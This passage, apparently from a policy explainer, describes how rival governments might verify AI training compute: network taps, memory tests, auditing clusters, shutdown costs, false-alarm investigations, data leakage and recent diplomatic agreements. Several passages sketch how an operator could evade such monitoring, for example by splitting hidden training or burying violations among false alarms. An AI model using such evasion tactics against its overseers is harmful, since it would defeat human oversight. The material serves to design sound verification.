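Some of the six layers share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors may both send their data to the same trusted clusters, so one compromised cluster could corrupt both results. All three technical layers focus on AI chips, so they would miss training spread across thousands of consumer devices, and they cannot find unregistered chips on their own. The three layers that rely on people would all be weaker if the operator used a small, loyal and closely watched team.

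Pairing a technical layer with one that relies on people is better than pairing two similar layers. Someone who tampers with a chip's design needs help from engineers, and any of them might talk. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

Small violations can also add up. An operator might split hidden training between declared chips and a small secret site, keeping each part too small for the relevant check to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest making each check sensitive enough to detect violations half as large as the total that matters.

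### A complete system for rival states

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working paper of June 2026, describes how a system might combine many of these checks. It assumes that the operator is a government working with all its companies to cheat, and that the verifier is a rival government trying to steal their secrets. The system would have to fit existing data centres, be installable within weeks or months, and ideally cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors.

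Its main components are:

- **Network taps.** These send the verifier hashes of the traffic entering or leaving a group of servers.
- **A manifest.** The operator lists which hashes belong to which piece of work, such as a reply to a user.
- **Memory tests.** These resemble the test in which Monfared and colleagues filled most of a chip's memory with random data, but they cover whole servers. A server reads its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two, so a late answer suggests that the data has moved. Cankaya knows of nobody who has yet distinguished two servers' memories this way over a network.
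- **An auditing room.** This holds the three separately trusted clusters that re-run samples of the work and compare results.
- **AI inspectors.** Programs read the sampled work and judge whether it broke a rule.
- **Physical security.** Besides guards and sensors, the site has jammers and filters to block secret signals sent by radio or through power lines.

The system records evidence for auditors to evaluate later. As long as the operator keeps the data behind the hashes, auditors can re-examine old work with better software, so a cheat would have to fool future inspection programs as well as current ones.

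In an online discussion of the *System overview*, Cankaya suggests starting with checks on inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. Inference is easier to monitor because a few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so taps only have to cover their links to the outside. Training may connect a whole cluster, so the taps have to surround all of it or record traffic on the much faster links inside.

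*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Taps inside the data centre would probably have to be added in phases. That order is awkward for verifying declared training compute, because the checks on training would come last.

Cankaya also expects that verifying a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, won't be enough to prevent covert AI development. The *System overview* instead calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass through a model. It considers rules that require approval before anyone uses a model, even inside the company that made it, and rules that ban uses such as fraud or secret influence campaigns. A compute total can't show whether an operator followed either kind of rule, because a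 model trained with a permitted 10^25 FLOP could help a student or a fraudster.

This is a strong argument about rules on how people use AI, but some rules need only a compute total, including the legal thresholds in the EU, California and New York. War on the Rocks considers a US–China agreement under which each country would declare training runs above a set size, mainly to avoid surprising the other. A verified total would largely serve that purpose, and it would reveal much less than a record of every forward pass.

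### Would it be simpler to switch the chips off?

An agreement could instead require data centres to shut down until the checks are ready. The verifier would then only have to confirm that the chips were off. A power meter can show whether a site is drawing 26 megawatts or almost nothing, even if it can't distinguish training from inference. The operator wouldn't have to reveal anything about its models.

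A shutdown wouldn't help find hidden chips, though. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which discusses agreements to halt or limit AI development, treats tracking chips as a separate goal from verifying that the tracked chips aren't doing large-scale training. Hidden chips would also become more valuable during a shutdown, because a cheat could use them to get ahead while everyone else had stopped.

If an hour on an H100 is worth $2, shutting down 29,000 of them would cost about $1.4 million a day, or $250 million over six months, and customers would lose the services those chips provide. Installing Cankaya's system while the chips keep running would avoid most of these losses, but until the installation is finished, the operator could do anything the incomplete checks would miss. A government may reasonably prefer the shutdown if it thinks one hidden run could be catastrophic, but probably won't if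 it mainly wants early warning of its rival's progress.

A shutdown agreement would also need a way to end. Engineers can't test a detector of hidden training without running some training, so a few data centres would have to stay open as test sites. Both sides would have to agree in advance on what test results were good enough to end the shutdown, or whichever side benefited from it could keep finding faults with the checks.

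Ansari describes a proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would use limits built into chips, licences and chip registers to stop work. This would be more selective than cutting the power, but it depends on hardware that doesn't yet meet the standard a treaty would need. Baker and colleagues treat pauses as an emergency measure, to be used while inspectors investigate a suspected violation.

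### What happens after an alarm?

In Cankaya's proposed system, the operator fails a challenge outright if the data behind the chosen hashes are missing or don't match. If re-running the work gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work, recorded a setting wrongly, or had a technical fault. Someone also has to investigate any disagreement between the auditing clusters.

The *System overview* leaves the investigation itself for later, partly because it is a political question. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps:

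1. Ask the operator to explain.
2. Concentrate on the chips, staff or jobs in question, for example by sampling them more often.
3. Use more intrusive methods. Tests might report more than a yes or no, or people might read the code, starting with the operator's own employees.
4. Demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty if the evidence remains ambiguous, so that an operator can't profit from a series of doubtful cases.

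The number of false alarms determines how many investigators the verifier needs. Suppose it re-runs 10,000 pieces of work a day, and 0.1% of honest work fails the check because of faults, producing ten false alarms a day. If each takes one investigator six working days to resolve, the verifier needs 60 investigators on duty every day. At a failure rate of 1%, it needs 600.

The investigators also have to stay alert. At ten false alarms a day, a violation that set off one alarm a month would be one case among about 300. A commenter on the *System overview* argued that a cheat could deliberately keep its violations hidden among the false alarms, so that the verifier learned to ignore the real ones. This is a serious objection to the idea that a single detection is enough to deter cheating, because the detection has to convince people that cheating took place.

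Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn which faults are typical, and to agree on a procedure for deciding whether a fault or the operator is to blame. Records of past faults would help the verifier detect large violations. If the verifier expects 300 random faults a month, the number will normally vary by about 17 in either direction, so 60 extra alarms would stand out but one would not. The verifier could still notice if failures kept happening in one type of job, since random hardware faults shouldn't be concentrated there.

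### What would the operator have to reveal?

Each step in an investigation shows the verifier more, so even an honest operator has reason to fear a false alarm. According to research by Coe and Vaynman, cited in War on the Rocks, arms control is rare because the access a state needs to be sure that a rival is complying can also expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could use in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building.

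Missile silos are fairly easy to tell apart from other structures, and satellites can count them. It is harder to tell what a fermentation tank is for, because it might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. AI data centres are large and easy to see, like silos, but their purpose can be as unclear as a tank's because the same chips may serve customers, analyse intelligence and do military work.

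To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could also learn from the answers how quickly the country can move its chips to a single urgent project, where its bottlenecks are and which sites its military uses.

Better analysis can extract more secrets from the same readings. Regular compute reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments, and gaps in chip availability might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, such reports could suggest when the next model is due. The verifier can also keep the data and analyse it later with better AI. Better detection could therefore make operators less willing to share the readings it depends on.

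A verifier can test data without seeing it. It receives only hashes from the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, and little more than a pass or fail from the auditing clusters. Both sides can inspect the parts that control where the data goes, such as optical splitters and one-way links, because these are simple devices with no computing logic.

If a dishonest verifier could smuggle out one bit with each of 10,000 results a day, it would need more than 4 million years to smuggle out a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. It would need only eight days for a 10-kilobyte description of a valuable training method.

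The real risk should be lower, because the operator sees every result and knows that its honest work should pass. The verifier's device could then send hidden information only by making deliberate mistakes, and Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many to tolerate. The auditing clusters would still need extremely careful protection because they handle model weights and customers' messages, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room housing the clusters might hold as few as three racks of servers, so it would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

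Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing room. The *System overview* calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 replies a day from a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all replies were non-compliant, even in a fleet of 200,000 chips. For a model 100 times as large, the same result would take about ten times as many GPUs. These figures are for inference, and proofs of training are much further away.

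These methods all protect the contents of the work better than the patterns around it. The verifier still needs to know where the chips are, how many there are and perhaps how much power they use, and hashing can't hide any of that. War on the Rocks calls for systems that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected country confirm what the verifier collected and kept. It describes this as unproven for frontier computing when the opponent is a state.

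### What have governments and companies agreed to?

The agreements announced by early December 2026 mostly concern dialogue and general principles. None of the terms reported so far would let a rival government check training compute.

Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, so a verifier would have no agreed text to check against.

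Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks might one day cover compute, but the compact is only a proposal. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller research projects are continuing, so an outsider couldn't verify the delay from a power meter showing that the chips were busy, and would also need to check what the chips were running.

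Some policy researchers want governments to start preparing now for stronger agreements. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list verification technology as one of seven areas for US action. They aren't certain that slowing AI development would be worth the disadvantages, but they argue that their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible without preparation.

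Funding has been small compared with the cost of the systems that verifiers would have to monitor. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of tamper-resistant monitoring devices, enough to buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each. Funders expected to give another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for governance hardware more broadly.

The field is growing, however. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties that the Future of Life Institute initiated and about 40 people attended. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended another in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The engineering company Amodo Design is working on network taps and has begun experiments with wiping chips' memory.

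The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot used confidential computing to test an AI system for safety without exposing private information. This is useful experience for a verifier, but the pilot didn't measure how much computation was used to train a model. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers build and pilot more of these systems, then have world-class security teams, perhaps from intelligence agencies, try to defeat them before anyone manufactures them at scale.
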